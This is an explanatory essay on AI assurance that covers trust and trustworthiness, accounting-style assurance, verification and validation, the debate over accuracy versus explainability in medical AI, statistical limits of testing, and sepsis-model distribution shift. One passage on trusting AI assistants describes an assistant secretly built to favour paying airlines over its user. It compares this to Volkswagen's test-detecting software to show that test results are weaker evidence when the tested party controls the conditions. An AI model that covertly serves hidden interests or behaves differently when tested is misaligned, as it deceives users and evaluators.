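# Assurance of AI systems: what evidence justifies trust in their decisions

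## What assurance is and when trust is justified

Assurance of AI systems is the practice of producing evidence and arguments that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. Practitioners test systems, inspect the records of how developers built them, prove mathematical facts about them and watch how staff use them. They use their findings to argue for or against a hospital, a bank or an army relying on the system for a particular job. The word comes from accountancy, where auditors give assurance about a company's accounts. Safety engineers have their own tradition of assurance, and writers on AI have borrowed from both fields.

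Most AI systems now in use contain a model, a mathematical function whose numerical settings a computer has adjusted using many examples. Nobody writes down the rules it follows, so a model can be accurate even when no one, including its developer, can explain why an input led to a particular output. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) pointed to this opacity in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). If users cannot trace an output to its causes, they also struggle to hold anyone accountable for it.

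### A tool that reads scans

Radiologists at a hypothetical hospital receive about 300 chest scans a day and read them in order of arrival. An outside company offers the hospital an AI tool that scores each new scan for urgency and moves the highest-scoring scans to the front of the queue. A radiologist still reads every scan. The company trained the tool on old scans from three other hospitals and reports that, in its own tests, the tool put 95% of urgent scans in the first fifth of the queue.

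The other five are the worry, because a patient with a collapsed lung who is ranked near the bottom waits for hours behind people who are much less ill, and probably nobody notices until the delay has done harm. But if the tool works, refusing it also harms patients, because some whom a doctor could have seen in twenty minutes wait all afternoon. The head of radiology has to choose with only a brochure and a figure from other hospitals, and she cannot work out the model's reasons from its millions of numbers.

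### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is whether people, such as the head of radiology, rely on a tool, and trustworthiness is whether the tool deserves that reliance, whatever anyone thinks of it. People can trust a tool that isn't trustworthy or distrust one that is, so there are four combinations. CDEI named three of them, and the fourth, justified distrust, follows from the same distinction.

| | The hospital trusts the tool | The hospital does not trust the tool |
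|---|---|---|
| **The tool is trustworthy** | Justified trust: urgent patients get a doctor sooner | Unjustified mistrust: the hospital forgoes a real benefit |
| **The tool is not trustworthy** | Misplaced trust: some urgent patients wait at the back | Justified distrust: the hospital avoids the harm |

The grid is a simplification, since trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees. It also leaves out people's reasons for trusting. CDEI wrote as if trust and trustworthiness together were enough for justified trust, but suppose the head of radiology buys an excellent tool because she liked the salesman. Her trust is well placed only by luck, and the same habit could lead her to buy a bad tool next year. DSIT's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) adds the requirement that trust rest on reliable evidence. In this stricter sense, justified trust is trust in a trustworthy system that someone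 holds because of good evidence that the system is trustworthy. Evidence can also mislead a careful person. If she checks everything she reasonably could and the tool is still bad, her trust is misplaced, but she isn't to blame. Distrust can also be right by luck, as when a doctor who dislikes all computers turns down a dangerous tool.

DSIT also writes of trusting "the use of an AI system", where CDEI mostly wrote of trusting the system. This smaller change in wording matters as much in practice, because a tool might deserve trust for sorting adults' chest scans but not children's, so nobody can say whether it is trustworthy without specifying the use.

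On CDEI's account, the hospital faces two obstacles to justified trust in the tool. The information problem is that someone has to evaluate reliably and consistently whether the tool is trustworthy. The communication problem is that the people who hold the resulting evidence must get it to those who need it, at a level of complexity they can handle. Solving one does not solve the other. The company may have tested the tool well but reported the results in 400 pages that no radiologist will read, or it may have written a clear one-page summary of tests that measured the wrong thing. DSIT later divided the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating, which splits the information problem into gathering data on how a system behaves and judging that data against a benchmark.

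### What accountants mean by assurance

Shareholders had the hospital's problem long before AI. They cannot check a company's books themselves, and the managers who can are the people with a motive to flatter them. The IAASB, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose auditing standards many countries have adopted, describes an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion, and thereby raises the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the matter. CDEI took over the five elements of such an engagement for AI. They fit the scan-reading tool fairly easily:

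- A relationship among three parties: a practitioner who does the checking (a testing laboratory, say), a responsible party (the company) and the intended users of the report (the hospital).
- An appropriate subject matter, meaning something identifiable that a practitioner can measure consistently. How the tool orders adult chest scans qualifies. The company's commitment to patients does not.
- Suitable criteria, the benchmarks for judging the subject matter, such as the share of urgent scans that must reach the first fifth of the queue.
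- Sufficient and appropriate evidence. Sufficiency concerns quantity; appropriateness concerns quality, that is, relevance and reliability. A million scans from a children's hospital would be plentiful evidence about the wrong patients.
- A written report that states a conclusion.

Accountants also distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner works until the risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. A buyer who reads "our review found no evidence of error" in a report on an AI tool and concludes that the tool works has mistaken limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

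The third element, suitable criteria, is often missing for AI systems. An auditor can check accounts against a financial reporting framework, but much of what people want to know about an AI system has no equivalent. CDEI gave the example of whether an individual decision is fair in its context, which takes judgement. DSIT wrote that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The IAASB lets a practitioner who lacks suitable criteria for the whole subject narrow the work to an aspect that has them, though the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. That is honest but risky for AI, because a laboratory can certify the tool's accuracy on a standard collection of scans, for which a benchmark exists, without examining what worries the hospital most.

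The requirement for three separate parties has also loosened. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide for chartered accountants, requires the practitioner, the responsible party and the intended users to be separate. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the UK government accepts that firms developing AI can conduct assurance themselves. A developer's own tests can be good evidence, but an accountant would not call the result an assurance engagement, and the hospital would be right to ask who else has examined the system.

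### Claims, evidence, verification and validation

The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a statement, true or false, that a well-defined property will stay within certain limits, with limited uncertainty, for a certain time and under stated conditions. "The tool is safe" specifies none of these. A claim that does, and that someone could therefore show to be wrong, would be that for twelve months after installation, on adult chest scans from the hospital's two present machines, the tool will place at least 95% of urgent scans in the first fifth of the queue, with less than a 1% chance that the true share is lower.

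Evidence is the data that an argument uses to support a claim, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits. The argument explains why the data support the claim. The company's 95% figure describes three other hospitals, and it is evidence about this one only if someone gives grounds for thinking that the patients, machines and staff are similar enough. Engineers call the claim, argument and evidence, put together so that they can be audited, an assurance case.

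Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of checking that people often confuse. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, a precise written statement of what it must and must not do. Validation is checking that the specification fits the real need. Suppose the specification for the scan-reading tool requires it to rank scans by the probability that they show an abnormality, and engineers verify that it does this almost perfectly. The tool then ranks a patient with an old, harmless but very visible lung scar ahead of a woman with a small, fresh lung collapse that is harder to see. It has met its specification, but the hospital needed a ranking by how much harm a delay would do, and verification could not have revealed the difference.

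### Three American definitions

Agreement on words has been slow. Ward, Stanley and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, counted more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports on AI assurance. As Ward and colleagues (2024) report in *The AI Assurance Landscape*, these share no common vocabulary, and some define their terms in circles. Their own scheme, an attempt at repair, has 11 categories and 66 more specific needs, and "reliable" appears in it under three separate categories. (In what follows, reliability means how often a system gives acceptable results under stated conditions of use.)

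Definitions of assurance differ on whether it is a product or a process. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, treats it as a product. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) defines assurance as the result of informing and evaluating practices that can provide justified confidence that a system operates "in context in a trustworthy fashion and as claimed". MITRE treats assurance as a process of discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life so that the system benefits its stakeholders. An earlier MITRE wording, which NTIA quotes, included justified confidence, but the later version that Ward and colleagues use omits it. Under that later version, a company that finds and fixes a fault in the scan-reading tool has done assurance even if the hospital never hears of it and so has no better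 grounds for trust. MITRE's version does have the advantage of covering the system's whole life, since evidence from the day of purchase goes out of date as the hospital replaces its scanners and its patients change.

The most useful of the three definitions for someone making a decision comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. Applying this definition means establishing whose trust the decision depends on, how much confidence they require, and how much confidence the evidence supports.

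Different people need different evidence to trust an AI system. The company's directors want to know about profit and liability, the regulator wants to know whether the system complies with the law, and the radiologist wants to know when to overrule the ranking. Tate gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max's return to service with American Airlines, which publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This was irrelevant to regulators, but it may well have reassured passengers.

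How much confidence is required depends on what is at stake. If the hospital uses the tool only to prioritize routine scans, where a mistake means a day's wait, modest evidence may be enough, but it will not be enough in the emergency department. How much confidence the evidence supports is a separate question. Tate compares machine learning to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. Where the evidence falls short, the hospital can gather more, refuse the tool, or lower the stakes, for instance with a rule that no scan waits longer than two hours whatever its score.

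Tate considers a system trustworthy if it dependably does what its makers intend and dependably avoids doing harm when people use it correctly, and if the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. The last condition is unusual. It makes a self-driving car untrustworthy, however good its software, if the car needs its bored passenger to take over in a sudden emergency. Tate also cites scan-reading systems that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but, in clinical practice, raised costs without improving detection. He repeats the explanation that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. The study he cites for this dates from 2008, seven years before the one he cites for the clinical failure, so it can show that such an effect exists, but not that it caused this failure. Whatever the cause, the failure supports the point that testing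 the model alone doesn't show how doctors will use it.

### Accuracy and two kinds of reason

Tate thinks explanation is only an incomplete form of assurance, although many people expect it to settle whether trust is justified. They reason that if the tool could tell the radiologist why it ranked a scan first, she could judge for herself. Tate counts an explanation as useful when it improves people's reliance on a system or raises their confidence in a claim about it. The second criterion is too generous, because a fluent but false explanation also raises confidence.

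Suppose the tool is right about 95 urgent scans in 100, and beside each score it shades part of the lung and prints "suspected collapse". The radiologist can follow that reason and would accept it, but the score might actually depend on a faint mark that the portable scanner leaves on its images. Staff use that scanner for patients too ill to move, so the mark predicts urgency very well until the hospital starts using the scanner for everyone. By contrast, a rule that puts the oldest patient first is easy to build, and anyone can inspect it and see how it ordered the queue, but it would miss most collapsed lungs in young patients. A printout of every multiplication inside the model would accurately record how it reached each score, but in a form no person could use.

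An AI system can be accurate, give a reason that a person can follow, or give the reason that actually produced its decision, and it can do one of these without the others. It is still an open question which of them a hospital needs before it may rely on such a tool, and what evidence could show that the tool meets that need.

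## The arguments over whether reliability alone justifies trust

Suppose a head of radiology knows only that a scan-reading tool is usually right. Philosophers disagree about whether she may rely on it. Some hold that well-tested reliability is enough and that patients will die if doctors wait for reasons. Others reply that people use a machine poorly when they cannot follow its reasoning, or that patients have a right to reasons however accurate the machine is. Most of the argument is about medicine, where doctors already rely on many things that nobody understands.

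### Aspirin, lithium and the case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for reliability, using examples from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century and still aren't certain why it works. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), who oppose London, quote both examples in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* and add a third from another writer, electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. Doctors had good grounds for using these treatments because patients got better, and on London's argument the same kind of evidence is enough to justify using a diagnostic model.

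In medicine, satisfying theories have also made harmful treatments seem reasonable to experts. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could from women with cancer because theory predicted that this would make recurrence less likely. It took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false. In a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements had higher rates of lung cancer and death than those who did not.

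Doctors' own judgement is opaque too. A clinician who decides that a trial result does not apply to a frail old man draws on associations she may be unable to state, and an equally qualified colleague might decide otherwise. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, complains that professionals overrate their skill at such predictions and undervalue statistical methods. With a computer model, anyone who has enough cases with known answers can count the errors. Choosing a less accurate system because it is simpler puts patients at risk. In a line that Hatherley and colleagues quote, London writes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show a benefit that makes up for this risk.

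Hatherley and colleagues grant that the drug analogy is a strong argument against banning opaque systems outright. It is a much weaker defence of the scan-reading tool. Doctors were justified in using lithium because patients who took it did better. The company's 95% figure describes where scans landed in a queue, and nobody has measured whether patients did better as a result. For the analogy to hold, the tool would need a trial with patients' health as the outcome. Hatherley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that even the most accurate medical systems lacked evidence of that kind.

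A lithium tablet is also the same in every hospital, while a model's output can change with the make of scanner. London can fairly reply that patients in the clinic often differ from those in drug trials, so doctors already have to judge whether a trial's result carries over. But doctors usually know something about which differences matter. For example, they know that failing kidneys let lithium build up in the blood, even if they cannot say how it steadies mood. With an opaque model, they may not know which differences to look for.

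### Computational reliabilism

The drug analogy is an argument from examples, and Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has supplied a theory to go with it. Reliabilists in epistemology, the study of knowledge, hold that a belief is justified if it came from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A child who sees a dog is justified in believing that a dog is there, though she knows nothing about optics. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies this to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one that gives true outputs most of the time. ("True" here means adequate for the purpose.)

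By "most of the time" Durán means more than a good record. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the theory as a frequentist one, but Durán prefers to speak of propensity: the algorithm would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, if those cases came up. Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so he looks for what he calls reliability indicators, of three types:

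- Technical performance, such as test scores and the results of formal methods.
- Scientific practice, meaning that the system draws on established theory or that experts in the field have assessed it.
- Social scrutiny, in which a wider community debates the system and accepts or rejects its results.

Durán compares relying on an AI system to relying on a microscope. Scientists rely on a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics, the observer is trained, and other scientists are competent to reject the observer's reports.

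Durán's test case is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. The area under its ROC curve was 0.954, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen "criminal" face above a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. Durán misreads this as being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original network had not merely memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that they had any justification for believing from a person's face that he is a criminal. The reason, according to Buijsman (2026) in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, is that experts do not regard facial structure as a sign of criminality, so the system fails the theory's test of reliability whatever it scores.

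That verdict seems right, but it shows how much Durán means by "reliable". He can reject the face classifier without examining how it works, because photographs of faces are the wrong input. Chest scans are the right input for finding collapsed lungs, so the same check would pass a scan-reading tool that relies on the mark left by a portable scanner. Social scrutiny might catch the fault if a critic thought to look for it. Otherwise someone would have to find out what the model responds to, which is the kind of inquiry the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

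Durán argues that looking inside a model would not help, because it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it. But he concedes in a footnote that a defender of explanations could use them to show that the network had ignored the scientifically relevant parts of the pictures. That use is not circular, because the standard of relevance comes from outside the model. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, found that Durán's earlier work with Karin Jongsma on medical AI describes transparency both as not always necessary and as necessary but insufficient.

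Reliabilism may be right that a child can be justified in believing what she sees without knowing that her eyes are reliable. But for a hospital's trust in a tool to be justified, it also needs good evidence that the tool is trustworthy. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* examines what justifies someone's belief that a system is trustworthy. Buijsman instead distinguishes being justified in believing a system's output from being justified in using the system on people, and he disputes Durán's position only on the second.

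### What the doctor and the machine get right together

In most high-stakes settings, a model advises and a person decides. The model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the decisions unless we also know how the person uses the advice. Hatherley and colleagues point to research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when following it would give better results. This aversion is common among experts, people who have seen the system make a mistake, and users who perceive the system as opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore help patients more than a more accurate one that doctors ignore.

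Hatherley and colleagues add that if doctors prefer interpretable systems, designers have reason to build them even if the preference is a prejudice, since a tool has to be used to help anyone. This is sound commercial advice but a poor guide to trustworthiness, because it would support any feature that doctors like. On the main point, they are closer to London than either side's language suggests. London objects to a blanket preference for simple models, while they object to one for accurate models. Both therefore leave room for evidence from practice, and they differ mostly over who has to produce it.

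Buijsman goes further and argues that an accurate but opaque system can make the joint decision worse. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. Buijsman attributes this to people keeping their first answer in 72% of disagreements. That cannot fully explain the drop, because if people had chosen at random which 28% of disagreements to switch on, their score would have risen by about 8.5 points (0.28 × (86 − 55.5)). Either they switched mostly when the system was wrong, or the two figures come from groups that differed to begin with.

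His other main example is more troubling for those who think accuracy is enough. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. The first group also spent less time and clicked less, apparently because they had stopped paying attention.

Neither experiment shows that opacity was to blame. A recruiter might pay just as little attention when using an accurate system that she understood. Buijsman admits that the usual explanations, such as scores for how much each feature counted, have done little to improve people's decisions. He replies that people who see these scores are no better at predicting the system's next output, so the scores have not given them understanding and the studies cannot show that understanding is useless. That is fair, but it makes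 his thesis hard to refute, because he can discount any explanation that fails. His better evidence comes from studies in which explanations helped. In a few, researchers designed explanations to make the advice easy to check, and people followed wrong advice less often. In another, by Spatola, people solving puzzles with a chatbot that gave only answers relied on it more than people who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped.

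A reliabilist can accommodate much of this by assessing the reliability of the doctor and machine together, rather than of the machine alone. If they do badly together, the pair is an unreliable process, and a reliabilist need not defend it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) takes this approach. It treats complementarity, meaning that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone, as one more indicator of reliability. This gives up the claim that a model's accuracy is enough to justify trust, but still judges by results. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system really does improve final decisions, there is no argument from outcomes against it.

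He would rather give the machine a different job than drafting the final decision. One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and further tests, and the doctor then makes a diagnosis that she can explain from the test results. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each image independently, in place of the usual two radiologists, and either could send a woman for further tests. The scan-reading tool already fits this pattern in part, because a radiologist reads every scan and can explain her diagnosis without mentioning the tool. But she cannot explain why a patient waited four hours, because the tool's ranking determined the wait. The wait may matter more to someone with a collapsed lung than the wording of the diagnosis.

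### Reasons that a person can contest

So far both sides have argued about results, but there is a separate argument for explanations, which is that people may need them to contest decisions. If a benefits office stops a woman's disability payments because of a model's score, she may think that the model's data are wrong, that it lacks her latest diagnosis, or that it treated three weeks of part-time work as proof that she can hold a job. A copy of her file lets her correct the first two mistakes, but she can contest the third only if someone can tell her that the three weeks counted against her.

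Buijsman collects several grounds that philosophers give for thinking she has a right to know. Vredenburgh appeals to informed self-advocacy, which requires people to know how the rules work so that they can plan around them and later get mistakes corrected. Vaassen and Chan appeal to autonomy. Lazar appeals to democratic legitimacy, since whoever runs the system holds power over her and has to answer for it. On all these views, she has a complaint even if the office's decisions have become more accurate on average, and even if the decision about her was correct.

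In defence of opaque systems, Krishnan, who argues against interpretability, points out that an office can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without knowing how the model works. This protects groups, but the woman still would not know what to dispute. The office could also publish the system's goals, error rates and arrangements for human oversight, which would let people object to the system as a whole but not to a single decision. Henin and Le Métayer propose letting her put forward a different decision rule and have it tested against the existing one. Buijsman answers that with an opaque model nobody knows exactly where the existing rule's boundaries lie, so it is hard to say what the new rule corrects.

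A more promising reply is to have a person decide her case afresh. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims with high scores and sends the rest to an employee, who judges them without AI help. Nobody needs to contest a payment, and every refusal comes from someone who can give reasons. The weakness is that the employee knows the system did not clear the claim. The insurer tries to counter this by presenting these claims as complicated cases that need human attention, and employees do pay a sizeable portion of them.

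​​​​

The argument from contestability seems to deserve more weight in some settings than in others. A man with a collapsed lung cannot argue about his place in the queue, and he would presumably choose the most accurate ranking. A woman who has months to appeal a decision uses the appeal to defend herself. Accuracy and reasons may also conflict less often than both sides assume. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that once developers specify where and for what they will use a model, they can sometimes settle the choice on evidence alone, without weighing moral values. Where a real conflict remains, measurement cannot determine how much accuracy the woman's right to reasons is worth.

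### When an explanation adds to trust

Ferrario and Loi argue that whether an explanation can add to justified trust depends on who is doing the trusting. They define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. An explanation fosters justified trust only if it gives someone good grounds to believe that the system is trustworthy and she checks it less because of that belief. A doctor who stops checking because she likes the look of the screen does not meet this condition, nor does one who thinks the tool is good but still examines every output for obvious errors.

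Ferrario and Loi think that explanations add nothing to a doctor's grounds for trusting an AI tool. Tests measure how reliable a model is, and explaining its outputs does not make it more accurate. Reading an explanation is also a way of monitoring the tool, so a doctor who reads one each time is trusting the tool less. One objection is that developers use explanations to find and repair faults. Ferrario and Loi reply that the tests on the repaired model then justify the doctor's trust, regardless of how the developers found the fault.

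A record of reliability justifies trust only if the tests are varied enough. A model that relies on the mark a portable scanner leaves on its images would do well on a million old scans from hospitals that keep that scanner for their sickest patients. A doctor could learn of this reliance from an explanation of the model, but not from those tests. Ferrario and Loi are right that she should prefer an opaque model that has succeeded in many diverse cases to an explainable one that has passed only a few narrow tests, but she may not have that choice.

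They think explanations can help patients and the rest of the public, for whom the question is whether to trust the doctor and the machine together. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a usually more accurate system about whether a patient has skin cancer. She asks for an explanation, which highlights the pixels that counted most. These lie well away from the lesion, so she overrules the system. Her patients have reason to trust her and the system together because she does not trust the system completely.

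The example works only if the highlighted pixels drove the output. If they did not, she may have rejected a correct diagnosis. Ferrario and Loi also suggest that the public can treat explainability as a sign that a doctor-system pair is reliable, because there is hardly any large-scale test data on particular doctors using particular systems. But only such data could show that pairs with explanations do better, so for now the link between explainability and reliability is a guess, and Ferrario and Loi call for experiments to test it.

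### Trusting an assistant and its maker

When an AI assistant plans and carries out tasks for a user, such as booking travel or managing money, the user needs to know whose interests it serves as well as whether it is reliable. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) distinguish competence, the ability to do what users expect, from alignment, the fit with the user's values and interests. They apply both to the assistant and to its developer. In their example, a user thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. Even if the assistant books flights without error, it may not deserve her trust.

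A reliabilist could answer that the task was wrongly specified. If the task is to book the trip that the user would choose with full information, then an assistant that gives preference to airlines that pay for it is unreliable, and a test could show this. This answer is partly right, but someone must think to run the test and have the access to do so. Manzini and colleagues stress that developers know what they have optimised an assistant for and users generally do not. Developers also have a motive to conceal some of this, and they can change the product after the test. Volkswagen, whose emissions scandal the paper cites as a betrayal of customers' trust, sold cars with software that recognised official tests and cut emissions during them. A record of good results is therefore weaker evidence when the party being tested controls the conditions.

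Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence about the assistant's design and the developer's internal practices, as well as evidence from outside bodies with the power to check both. They do not think this evidence can amount to proof, and they leave open how much evaluation is enough and whose values should count when a user wants something harmful. They all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, which build assistants, so their call for outside checks is contrary to what one might expect their employer to want. They described their account as speculative because advanced assistants had not yet been released to the public when they wrote.

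### The facts on which the dispute turns

Much of the disagreement is about factual questions that philosophers cannot settle by argument. London's and Durán's positions require past reliability to carry over to new cases. Durán's definition refers to an appropriate range of cases, so someone has to decide which cases belong in that range and how much can be inferred about them from past ones. Grote and Buchholz note that nothing guarantees in advance that a machine-learning model's outputs are correct. Any guarantee depends on having enough data and on the data representing the setting where people will use the model. The case for reliability is strong if tests can establish that these conditions hold, but much weaker if models often pass good tests by using shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the old data without being good reasons for it.

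The opposing side needs explanations to be faithful, meaning they must report what actually produced the decision. Otherwise, someone could waste an appeal contesting a reason the model never used. Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretable systems but are doubtful about post-hoc explanations. A separate method typically produces these after the decision, and they only approximate the model's calculation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an approximation can still improve a doctor's practical understanding of a system and make the two more accurate together. That may well be so, but it depends on how close the approximation is and whether doctors can tell when it is wrong.

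Even a faithful explanation has to change what people do. It should lead the radiologist to overrule the tool more often when it is wrong, but not when it is right. Experimenters can count how often she overrules it in each case.

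## What tests and field records can show

A hospital can measure how reliable a scan-reading tool is by running it on scans whose urgency doctors have already established and counting the urgent ones it misses. Even if the tool misses none, the hospital cannot conclude that it never will, because a tool that misses one urgent scan in 100,000 would almost certainly get the same result. But the hospital can work out how high the true miss rate could plausibly be.

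### How much a clean record supports

Call the miss rate p, where a miss means that the tool leaves an urgent scan out of the first fifth of the queue. If the cases are independent, the chance of n urgent scans without a miss is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually treat a rate as implausible if it would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time, so the highest plausible rate is the one for which

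(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A run of 3,000 urgent scans with no misses therefore supports a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, because that chance also depends on how common good tools were in the first place.

If one in 20 of the hospital's 300 daily scans is urgent, collecting 3,000 urgent scans takes 200 days. A single miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of urgent scans, so supporting the same claim would take about 4,700 of them. If the company changes the model to fix the miss, the count starts again, because the earlier scans tested a different model. Six scans of the same patient also provide less evidence than one scan from each of six patients.

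By the company's own figure, the tool misses 5% of urgent scans, so it has less than a 5% chance of getting through 60 of them without a miss. The precision of that figure depends on how many scans the company tested. If the tool caught 95 of 100 urgent scans, the true share it catches could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

### One failure in a billion hours

A bound of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough for sorting a queue, but it is far too weak for a system whose failure could kill hundreds of people. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of airliners in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of all aircraft of one type. Together, those aircraft make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the target is at most about one catastrophic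 failure in 10^9 hours.

By the 3/n rule, engineers would have to test the system for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby use a more lenient standard and still find the task impossible. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. (If every failure rate is assumed to be equally likely at the start, the chance is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is close to one half.) A billion hours of testing without a failure, about 115,000 years, would therefore give only even odds of running without failure for the next billion. With a thousand copies running at once, the test would still take more than a century.

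Yet regulators do certify airliners, and the safety record supports their decisions. Besides testing, engineers look for hazards, write requirements that deal with them, check the specification against the requirements, and check the finished system against the specification. This work gives them grounds for thinking that the system contains no dangerous fault, in which case it will never fail dangerously. Testing then only has to deal with the possibility that they are wrong.

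Conservative Bayesian inference combines engineers' prior confidence in a system with its record of operating without failure. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident that there is no dangerous fault. If there is one, nobody knows how often it would cause a failure, so the calculation assumes the rate that makes the prediction worst. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another 10n hours without one is at least 96%. Someone who began with no information would put it at about 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the gain as tenfold, since n hours without a failure now support confidence in the next 10n.

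Almost all of that 96% comes from the engineers' initial 95% confidence. If they had been only 50% confident, the same clean record would guarantee only about a 60% chance. The method therefore mainly helps people who already have good reasons to believe in a system.

Those who do have such reasons can reduce the testing further by initially seeking confidence in only a limited amount of operation. A new aircraft system might fly only 100,000 hours in total in its first year, and 10,000 hours of testing can support confidence in that much flying. The first year's flying then supports confidence in the second year's, and so on as the fleet grows.

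Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that machine learning qualifies for this reduction. Confidence that a system has no dangerous faults comes from understanding how it works, and a trained model is too opaque for that. Its developers hope that if it does well on its training examples, it will do well on similar ones. The scan-reading tool has an even weaker claim to the reduction, because nobody can start out 95% confident that it has no faults when its maker reports that it misses urgent scans.

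They prefer to place confidence instead in simple components that engineers understand and that limit what the model can do. For the hospital, the two-hour limit on waiting would be one such component. Engineers can check a timer the way they check an aircraft system, and with the timer in place, a missed scan delays the patient by at most two hours.

### When the new cases differ from the old ones

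All these calculations assume that future cases will resemble the ones tested. When the cases a model handles in use differ from those it was trained or tested on, engineers call the difference distribution shift. More testing on the original kind of case does not help, because it only measures performance on that kind more precisely.

More than half of American hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found 0.63. It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. According to the University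 of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis.

The gap also came from how sepsis was defined and which alerts were counted, perhaps more than from the difference in patients. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a doctor had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients. In the terms used earlier, Epic had verified its model against a specification that nobody had properly validated. The model may also have relied on a shortcut, since researchers quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suspect that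 some of its data encode doctors' own suspicion of sepsis.

Comparing hospitals within one study gives better evidence of distribution shift, because the researchers and their methods stay the same. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the sepsis model with more than 900,000 patients and got an average of 0.65. One of the three covered nine hospitals, where the figure ran from 0.54 to 0.72. The worst result came from the largest hospital, with about 234,000 patients, and had a 95% confidence interval of only 0.54 to 0.55. So narrow an interval doesn't show how well the model would work at another hospital, though a buyer might take it as a sign that the figure was dependable. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*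 reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, though such hospitals would seem to need it most.

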